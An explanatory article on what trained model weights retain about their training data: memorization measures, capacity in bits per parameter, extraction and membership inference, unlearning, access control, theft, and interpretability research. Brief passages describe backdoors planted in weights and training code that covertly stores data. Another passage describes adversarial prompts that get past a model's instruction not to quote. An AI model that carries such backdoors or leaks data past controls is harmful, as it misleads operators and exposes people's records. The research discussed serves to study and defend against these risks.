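# Information hidden in trained model weights: why it is hard to find, read and classify

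## What model weights are, and why they resist ordinary data controls

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They are stored in a file, which its owner can copy, sell, publish or lose like any other. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights, and the file can be terabytes in size. The model learns its weights from an enormous quantity of text, including private and copyrighted text, and it can reproduce parts of that text word for word. The file has no index or field names, so its owner cannot look up what information it holds. This makes it hard to decide who should be allowed to have a copy, or whether the law should treat the file as personal data.

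### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network consists of many simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes a value, called an activation, to other neurons. The network computes new activations for every input and then discards them. The weights stay the same from one input to the next and remain on the disk when the machine is off.

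A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. A program then picks one, and the process repeats. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "moon". The weights determine these probabilities, so whatever the model retains of its training text takes the form of higher or lower probabilities for the next token.

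Training runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It sets the weights by repeating these steps a vast number of times. Suppose a phone company uses a model with a single weight to predict which customers will renew their contracts, based only on how many times each one called the help line. The model multiplies the number of calls by its weight, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the product z into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.5.

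The first customer in the training data called twice and renewed. Two calls times the weight of 0.5 is 1.0, which the formula turns into 0.73. That is 0.27 below the right answer, 1. The correction is the error times the input times a step size of 0.5, or 0.27 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.27. The weight rises to 0.77, and the model would now give the same customer a probability of 0.82. The next customer called once and left. The model's output is 0.68 and the right answer is 0, so the weight falls by 0.68 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.34, to 0.43.

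Now suppose the company erases both customers' records but keeps the model, whose file contains the number 0.43. Both records affected that number, but nobody can recover either one from it, because countless other pairs of records would have produced the same number. A real model has billions of weights, and a single example can change many of them at once. This spreads out the traces of that example, but it also leaves far more room for its details to survive. How much room depends on the model's capacity.

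Few companies train a large model from scratch. They usually take a model that someone else has trained on general text and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, mentions code completion based on a firm's internal repositories and documents that follow its templates. The arithmetic is the same as in the original training, but the examples are now the firm's own files, which usually have rules about who may open them.

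### One customer record in a database and in a model

Organisations routinely identify sensitive data, locate it, label it, restrict who can access it, and delete it once they have no reason to keep it. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the early steps in *Data Classification Practices*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They built a collection of synthetic documents and ran commercial tools over it to discover, identify and label the sensitive items. One use they give for such labels is preparing data for AI training. The tools work on documents, but a company that has already trained its model also has the model's weights to control.

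In an invented example, a phone company's customer database records that Maria Lindqvist's phone number is 555-0142 and that she missed two payments in March. The company has also fine-tuned a language model on its support transcripts, one of which contains the same details.

The record is easy to identify in the database because its column is headed "phone", and a scanning tool can detect the format of a phone number even in a loose email. The weights file contains no such patterns, so a search for 555-0142 finds nothing, whether or not the model can recite the number. The company can scan the transcripts before training and question the model afterwards, but it has no equivalent scan for the weights file.

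The next step is to locate the data. According to the NIST (2026) bulletin that announced the draft guide, an organisation has to understand where sensitive data resides before it can protect it. In the database, Ms Lindqvist's data can be located by table and row. Lemley and Cooper observe that one could point to a particular set of 1s and 0s in an ordinary text file as the data, but generally cannot do so in a model. They add that AI companies are not concealing the answer, because even the people who build and train models typically don't know which pieces of information a model retains or where.

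A database administrator can label a single record or just the payments column, but a weights file can only be labelled as a whole, because no smaller part of it is known to correspond to a particular person or record. The rules for labelling models therefore have to settle whether one sensitive transcript among a hundred thousand routine ones makes the entire model confidential.

The mismatch between model weights and ordinary data controls does practical damage soonest in access control. A database can show missed payments to the billing department and hide them from marketing. Bhatt and colleagues describe how this kind of boundary fails when a firm fine-tunes a model on human-resources files and then gives the model to Bob, who works elsewhere and has no right to open them. Bob can get compensation policies from the model by asking, or come across them by accident while drafting an email.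 Output filters can catch text that looks like a card number, but they cannot detect whether a reply derives from documents Bob isn't allowed to see.

They propose that a user should have access to the fine-tuned model only if that user has the right to read every document used in the fine-tuning. The logic is hard to fault, but the rule is restrictive. If a firm trains a model on everything it owns, it may have no users who qualify. To let everyone use the model, the firm can train only on documents that everyone may already read. Microsoft sells a fine-tuning product built on this idea, which is a reason to treat with some caution the paper's claim that other defences are inadequate. The point about Bob doesn't depend on that claim.

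Deleting a record from the database takes one command and a wait for the backups to expire. For a model, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that there is no clean way to identify and delete a specific, contained piece of information from the weights. The owner can instead train a new model on data that never included the record. If Ms Lindqvist appears only in the fine-tuning transcripts, the company can go back to the general model and repeat the fine-tuning without her details, which is a tolerable amount of work. If her details were in the general model's original training data, the company would have to repeat all of that training, and do so again when the next person asks for deletion.

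### What a weights file may hold

Ms Lindqvist's phone number would be a verbatim record, an exact string that the model can reproduce. Such strings can be very long. Lemley and Cooper describe an extreme case from their own earlier research. Prompted with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta has released for download, generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. The output was a 99.2% match for the original, and most of the differences were in formatting and in British versus American spelling.

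A model can reveal a fact, such as that a customer missed two payments, without repeating any sentence of the transcript it came from. Bhatt and colleagues count such paraphrase as leakage too. Lemley and Cooper's other example is Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. When they gave the model the novel's opening sentences, the procedure that had extracted *Harry Potter* produced only invented prose. That prose still named the characters James Stark and Sandman Slim, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The model had retained information from the book, or from web pages that discuss it, but showed no sign of having retained the book's text.

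A weights file can also reveal whose records were in the training data. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The models were trained to write follow-up plans, so the patients' names appeared only in the inputs and were irrelevant to the plans. Even so, a fine-tuned model assigned those names clearly higher probabilities than it had before fine-tuning. If a model was trained on a hospital's patient records, evidence that a person's record was in the training data is also evidence that the person was a patient there.

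Models can also learn knowledge that could help someone do harm. Cooper and colleagues contrast a scientific paper on designing novel flu viruses with the general concept of how to synthesize a toxic molecule. A developer can leave the paper out of the training data. But a model may learn the concept from many chemistry texts, none of them sensitive by itself, so a routine that inspects documents one at a time would find nothing to flag.

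Weights can also hold planted behaviours, which are instructions for acting more than information about the world. Someone plants them by tampering with the training data or the weights so that the model responds wrongly, perhaps only when a certain trigger appears in the input. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an interview with two researchers who study the security of weights, raises the case of an attacker who alters a model's weights to disrupt a manufacturing process without stealing anything. An altered weight is a number like the others and carries no record of who changed it.

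### Presence and exposure

Four terms recur in research on information hidden in model weights. Memorization means that the weights encode a specific piece of training data, whether or not anyone extracts it. Extraction means getting memorized data out through the model's outputs. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Information is exposed to a person if they can get it out with the access they have and the effort they can put in, so exposure depends on the person as well as the model.

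*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an extraction test on data very similar to Ms Lindqvist's record. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, then prompted each model with the text that came before a phone number. An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced exactly the right digits.

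Information can be in a model's weights and still be practically impossible to extract by sampling its outputs. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B generates particular 50-token passages from books, and compared the results with those for passages from a matched book outside the training data. For some books, a probability just above 10^−27 was already too high to be explained by the text being predictable, so it counted as evidence of memorization. At that probability, someone who had sampled from the model a billion times a second since the Big Bang would still not expect to see the passage once.

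As Cooper and colleagues point out, failure to extract a text from a model is no evidence that the text was absent from training, because models don't memorize everything they train on and a given procedure won't extract everything they memorize. Commercial products also put filters between the model and the user, so a deployed system may never return a passage that its model has memorized, as Lemley and Cooper note.

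The evidence from Szep and colleagues is mixed on how likely a colleague would be to get Ms Lindqvist's details out of the fine-tuned model. They gave models the 50 tokens that preceded a patient's name, plus the name's first letter. A small Llama model with about one billion weights completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after. The first 25 were presumably good guesses at common German names, since Meta can hardly have had the hospital's private records in its training data, so only the excess over 25 is evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. The 91 correct completions covered just 15 distinct names, the same number as before fine-tuning. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, the number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. Without the first letter, the small model got one name right before fine-tuning and one after.

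Counting how often her record appears in the data doesn't settle the matter either. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that one model, Comma, correctly continued a passage in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more. The second figure rests on only 26 prompts, and another model, OLMo 3, managed 2.8% on 211 prompts for passages repeated that often. In the hospital data, repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the small Llama model produced a name. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more.

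### Theft and disclosure

People who speak of "securing the weights" usually mean protecting the whole file from theft, rather than controlling the information inside it. A long study by the research organisation RAND (2024) covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The file is valuable because it is expensive to produce, and it would be just as worth stealing if the model had been trained entirely on public-domain books. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, whereas a thief who has the finished weights pays only to run them, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

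A model's answers can reveal confidential data even if nobody steals the weight file. For example, a clerk with a legitimate account could ask the model a question and receive part of a customer's record in the reply. Encrypted storage, isolated networks and interfaces that resist copying protect the file, but they don't affect what the model's answers reveal to authorized users.

Theft makes disclosure worse because a thief can run the model without the product's filters and read probabilities directly instead of waiting for a passage to appear in the output. Lawful publication gives everyone the same access. RAND notes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, but for the people whose records are in the weights, publication carries the greatest risk of disclosure. Anyone can probe the file for as long as they like, including with methods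 invented later, and the company cannot recall the copies.

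## How training puts information into the weights, and how much fits

### Many corrections, one sum

A training run makes a long series of small corrections to the same set of weights, one for each batch of examples. If w₀ is a weight's starting value and Δ₁ to Δ_T are the corrections it receives over T steps, its final value is

w = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The file stores w but none of the terms on the right. The transcript that mentions Maria Lindqvist's missed payments changes many weights during fine-tuning, but so do thousands of other transcripts, and the final weights don't show what each one contributed.

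Keeping a log of the corrections wouldn't separate the contributions either. In the phone company's one-weight model, the first customer raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.77 and the second lowered it to 0.43. Subtracting the first customer's 0.27 from 0.43 leaves 0.16. Training on the second customer alone would have given 0.19 instead, because the size of the second correction depended on where the first had left the weight. In a real training run, every correction depends on all the earlier ones in the same way.

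Later examples can also overwrite information stored from earlier ones. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on random strings of 0s and 1s. Halfway through training, they replaced all the strings with new ones, and by the end the models could no longer reproduce the old ones. *Hubble* (2025) reports that language models with up to eight billion weights can likewise forget sensitive text that isn't repeated later in training.

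Training on other examples damages some memorized passages more than others. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from the whole training run. They calculated how much each example in a training step raises or lowers the model's error on a given passage. When a memorized passage occurred more than five times in the data, other examples kept changing the weights in ways that damaged the memory, so the passage needed repetition to last. Other examples interfered little with memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer.

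The explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from 32 passages of each kind and from simulated training steps. If it holds, a detail that appears once in a single transcript can last through a long training run, as long as nothing else in the data disturbs it. The calculation also requires training data and snapshots, which an ordinary weights file does not include.

### What counts as memorized

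Measuring memorization requires a more exact definition than "the weights encode a specific piece of training data", and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones.

One approach is to compare models that trained on a text with models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

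mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, M is the share of tokens in x that this model predicts correctly, and E is the average over many such models. To estimate the averages, the researchers trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with an accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that weren't. Training hundreds of versions of a large commercial model to repeat this procedure would be too expensive.

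Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits and need only the finished model and a second one for comparison. Their method relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns a text the probability p, a compression program that uses the model can encode the text in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. The total information that a trained model θ̂ holds about x is the saving

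mem(x) = H(x) − H(x | θ̂)

where H(x) is the length of the shortest code for x, and H(x | θ̂) is the length of the shortest code when the model is available. Part of this saving may come from general ability. A model that has learned arithmetic can predict the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having memorized them. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a reference model θ, which represents general knowledge of this kind of data, and split the total in two:

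unintended memorization = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

generalization = mem(x) − unintended memorization

In practice, they calculate H(x | θ) from the probability the reference model gives x, and H(x | θ, θ̂) from the higher of the two models' probabilities for x.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, had copyright disputes in mind and wanted a measure that a court could follow. Their adversarial compression ratio for a text y is

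ACR(y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output y exactly, and the bars stand for length in tokens. They count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. The measure can expose memorization that a model's owner has merely covered up. When they instructed a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotes, it refused an ordinary request for one, but a few well-chosen tokens still made it produce the quote. The ratio can also mislead, as they acknowledge, because "count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long output that no model needs to have memorized.

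The same text can count as memorized under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose every transcript at the phone company ends with the same 80-token notice about call recording, and the fine-tuned model reproduces the notice from a four-token prompt. The compression ratio is 20, so the notice counts as memorized by that measure. But its counterfactual memorization is about zero, because a model trained without one copy still trains on thousands of others. In real news data, Zhang and colleagues found that among articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39).

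The unintended memorization of the notice depends on the reference model. If a general model needs 150 bits to encode the notice and the fine-tuned model needs 5, the unintended memorization is the difference, 145 bits. If the reference model was also trained on the company's paperwork, the difference is close to zero.

Ms Lindqvist's phone number, which appears in a single transcript, could show the opposite pattern. Its counterfactual memorization may be high, but the number is so short that the prompt needed to produce it could be as long or longer, making the ratio 1 or less. The measure in bits seems the most suitable for judging what a file holds about one person, as long as the reference model has never seen that person's data.

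### How many bits fit

Capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data that a model can hold. To measure it, Morris and colleagues used data with no patterns to learn. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model that can compress a training sequence at all must have memorized something about it.

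Researchers trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (another word for weights). They trained each model for a million steps on larger and larger sets of sequences. The total number of memorized bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

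Average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models that used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models that used 32-bit numbers. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the precision doubled the file size but raised capacity by only 9%.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained a similar figure, 3.95 bits per parameter, when they retrained all the weights of a small model. They also tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a company can train without changing the original model. These held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At 2 bits, an adapter with 40 million parameters, a plausible size for a model with seven billion, could hold 10 megabytes of data. Even a firm that shares only its adapter is therefore sharing a file that could hold many customer records.

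One version of Meta's Llama 3, cited by Morris and colleagues, has eight billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. By comparison, a random seven-digit phone number carries about 23 bits.

The model therefore cannot hold all of its training text. But 0.002 is an average, not a limit on each record, so the weights can encode all 23 bits of one phone number and nothing about millions of other tokens. If the model used all 3.6 gigabytes of its capacity for phone numbers, it could store a seven-digit number for each of 1.2 billion people.

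Models memorize real text unevenly. Morris and colleagues trained a model on about 65,000 short sequences of mostly English web text, and some sequences took up far more of its capacity than others. The sequence with the rarest words, a line of Japanese, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from one token.

The 3.6-gigabyte figure is a rough extrapolation from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger. It also assumes that the larger model is trained on its data enough times to fill its capacity. In the experiments, even with a set of four million sequences, a model would have been trained on each sequence about 500 times. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that large language models typically go through their training data once.

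Models store more information when they see each fact more often. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. A model trained on text also needs some of its weights for grammar and general knowledge. For both reasons, 3.6 gigabytes probably overstates how much of its training text Llama has memorized. That figure could still understate the model's capacity, because ordinary training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

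Other experiments have given lower figures. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, counting only strings that a model predicted with at least 90% accuracy. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They looked for the smallest model that could learn a given number of random facts, each in a form like "Paris, capital of, France", after seeing every fact up to 40,000 times. Doubling the number of facts added only about two to the width the model needed, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. On that basis, a large model might hold far more than the proportional estimate suggests.

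However, their headline result leaves out the embedding table, which has a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each person or place in their experiments was its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts until it made up 99% of all parameters. When they counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, so their data fit the proportional estimate reasonably well for the file as a whole.

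The size of the weight file sets a limit that doesn't depend on any extrapolation. Eight billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, so they can't hold more than 16 gigabytes of information. Even if each token of the training text added just one bit of new information, 15 trillion tokens would add about 1.9 terabytes.

### What makes a record likely to stay

Repetition has the clearest effect on how much the weights retain. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in an adapter's training data and trained the adapter on that data three times. It retained an average of 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. Knowing 4.5 bits still leaves about four million candidates for the right number, while 18.9 bits leaves about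 180 and 23.8 bits leaves about six. The weights can therefore hold part of a secret, which narrows the search for someone who has other clues.

The type of training also mattered in this experiment. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers and gives it no text to imitate. The adapter stored nothing about the identifiers, because the model never produced one by chance and so never received a reward for doing so.

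Memorization depends on the size of the rest of the dataset as well as the number of copies. *Hubble* found that models memorize a password that appears once in a small dataset better than the same password in a larger one. This is a concern for fine-tuning, where a company's dataset may be tiny compared with those used for general training.

Exact copies are only part of the repetition in a dataset. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Of the sequences that occurred exactly 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 copies with small differences. A company that removes only exact duplicates may leave most of the repetition in place. Ms Lindqvist's number might appear in five transcripts, in a slightly different sentence each time, and a search for identical passages would miss all five.

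Rare text can also be easier to memorize, despite having few copies. In Morris and colleagues' test, 17 of the 20 sequences the model memorized most contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English data. Zhang and colleagues likewise found the highest memorization scores among texts in capital letters, tables and multilingual pages. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other training data mostly didn't affect rare memorized passages, which may explain the pattern.

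Larger models memorize more. According to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the share of sequences a model memorizes rises by a roughly constant amount each time its size doubles. It is less clear whether larger models also memorize faster. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer repetitions, and that their largest model could memorize some new 100-bit strings after seeing them once, if it had already trained on other random strings. Eichin and colleagues found that larger Pythia models forgot less but did not memorize faster.

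### Whether models need to memorize rare cases

If memorization is such a nuisance, developers might try to train models that don't do it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this would make the models less accurate. His argument is about classifiers, which assign a label to each input, such as "bird" to a photograph. He defines the memorization of the label yᵢ of example xᵢ as

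mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without example i]

where S is the training set and h is the trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this definition to language models.

Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs contains exactly one kingfisher seen from behind. If about one photograph in 50,000 shows this view, similar pictures will turn up in use, and a classifier that has memorized the label will get them right. But the picture may also be so unusual that nothing like it will practically ever recur, in which case memorizing its label is useless. The training procedure can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it has to memorize both kinds of example to get the useful ones right.

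Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of the kinds of example that appear exactly once in the training set. If many kinds are rare, but not vanishingly rare, the errors from not fitting them add up. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 possible kinds, and the nth most common is 1/n as frequent as the most common. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a classifier that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

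The mathematics is sound, but it applies to real data only if there are many rare kinds of example and the classifier cannot work out their labels from the other examples. Feldman cites classifiers trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training. On pictures of house numbers, one such classifier was 82.7% accurate, while the same design without the limit reached 92.8%. That fits his theory, although the limit may also reduce accuracy in other ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments on images and language supported the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

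Zhang and colleagues ran a partial test on text, measuring how much each training document improved a model's predictions on documents outside the training set. Documents with little memorization had little influence, as Feldman would expect. But influence also fell sharply for documents with memorization scores above 0.4, and many of the most memorized were low-quality text. Much of what these models memorized therefore had no visible use, though the set of outside documents was fairly small and may have contained nothing that some of the memorized documents could help predict.

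Feldman's theorem also doesn't show that a model needs to memorize personal records, because it concerns labels. A classifier can memorize that a photograph shows a kingfisher without storing the photograph. A medical model may need to retain a rare combination of symptoms and the diagnosis that went with it, but it doesn't need the patient's name. The argument also gives no reason to retain Ms Lindqvist's phone number, since it doesn't help predict anyone else's. Ordinary training may retain it anyway, because a wrong digit in a phone number adds to the training error like any other wrong token.

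Developers can therefore remove names and numbers from the training data without losing the benefit Feldman describes. The conflict is harder to avoid when the useful fact is itself sensitive, as when only one patient in a hospital's records has a particular disease.

### Data hidden on purpose

Someone can also put information into the weights deliberately. Security researchers have shown since 2017 that a person who supplies the training code can make a model store chosen training data while still performing its normal task about as well as an honestly trained model. The supplier doesn't need to see the data during training, but does need access to the model afterwards. For example, if a hospital runs an outside supplier's code on patient records in a sealed computing environment and then lets the supplier take the trained model away, the model could contain some of those records. Checking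 the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

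## Whether the internal code of a network can be read

An inspector could look for data that someone hid in a model, or that training stored by accident, by trying to work out what each part of the network does. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability research. Anyone with the weights file can run the model on a text and record every activation, but it is hard to tell what the activations mean. For several years, most researchers in the field believed that individual neurons rarely have a single meaning, but since October 2026 they have been arguing about whether that was a mistake.

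### Neurons with several meanings

If a network has a separate neuron for each concept, such as one that is active for dogs and another for Korean, an inspector can label the neurons one at a time. But a network can also use a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern of activations across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The inspector then has to find the patterns before labelling them.

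Researchers who looked for neurons that represent a single concept, such as dogs, mostly found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models.

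The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed combination of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, set out the hypothesis.

### Five concepts in two neurons

Suppose two neurons in the phone company's model have to represent five concepts: billing, French, apologies, routers and weekends. If each neuron represented only one concept, three concepts would be left out. The network can instead represent each concept as a direction, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle.

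| Concept | Direction | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| French | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Apologies | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Routers | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Weekends | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Both neurons are now polysemantic. Neuron A, for instance, is positive for billing, French and weekends. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbouring concepts and −0.81 for those two places apart.

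Later parts of the network can test for a concept by multiplying each activation by that concept's entry in the table and adding the two products. When a text is only about billing, the activations are 1 and 0. The test then gives 1 for billing, 0.31 each for French and weekends, and −0.81 each for apologies and routers. If the network discards every result below 0.5, only billing remains, which is correct despite the overlap.

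If the text is an apology about a bill, the activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, and the tests give 0.19 for billing, 0.19 for apologies and 0.62 for French. The network misses both concepts in the text and detects French, which isn't there. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay introduction to the subject, has a similar example in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

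Such errors are tolerable if concepts rarely coincide. If each of the five occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in about one text in a thousand, compared with 81% of texts if each occurs in half of them. In a larger network with 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03, so the network can fit many more than 1,000 directions that barely interfere with each other.

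Superposition would make a weights file much harder to inspect. The file stores the weights neuron by neuron, but the concepts would lie along directions the file doesn't list, so an inspector who examined one neuron at a time would see only mixtures of concepts.

### Recovering the directions with a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activations of one layer, x, and converts them into a longer list of numbers, f₁ to f_m, which researchers call features. It then uses the features to produce x̂, an approximate copy of the original activations. Training minimizes

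|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

where no feature can be negative and λ sets the price of using features. The squared term rewards an accurate copy. The sum rewards the autoencoder for keeping most features at zero on any one input, which is what "sparse" means. With five features and the two neurons above, a well-trained autoencoder would turn the activations 1 and 0 into one active feature, for billing. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

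The penalty that favors few features can also produce wrong answers. An apology about a bill gives the two neurons exactly the same activations as French at 62% strength. The penalty is 2λ for describing these activations as billing plus an apology, but only 0.62λ for describing them as French, so the autoencoder would output French. Two neurons are an extreme case, but the autoencoder has no access to the true list of concepts in a large network either. It finds a sparse description of the activations, which may not be the one the network uses.

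Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers separated the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Many of the features had recognizable subjects, and one seemed to represent God. If the method had worked as well on large models, it might have given the owner of a weights file something like a table of contents.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how much of this confidence had gone by 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model found different features. Labels that had looked exact turned out to be vague. A feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. In practical uses such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

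One such method is the linear probe. A researcher records activations on many texts about cats, averages them, and uses the result as a direction that stands for cats. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform autoencoder features. These methods don't help much with a file of unknown contents, because they require examples of what they are meant to find. Autoencoders were appealing because they might turn up things nobody had thought to look for.

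Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of the field, has suggested that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

### The case that networks are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now believes that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes inhibit it.

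The V-shape explanation covers cases that "cats and cars" doesn't, which counts in its favour. But according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. The V shape may therefore explain why one neuron detects both without fully describing what the neuron detects.

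Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from one meaning to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Another responded to "pr", to some web addresses in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. Someone who hadn't done this would have recorded three unrelated meanings.

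Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, from the same 2020 paper. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and Olah thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. When he modernized the architecture but kept the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than unrelated ones. For example, a small version had a neuron for all cars where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.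 If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, the small versions should have mixed them the most. These results are a serious problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1, though an image classifier has far less to store than a language model.

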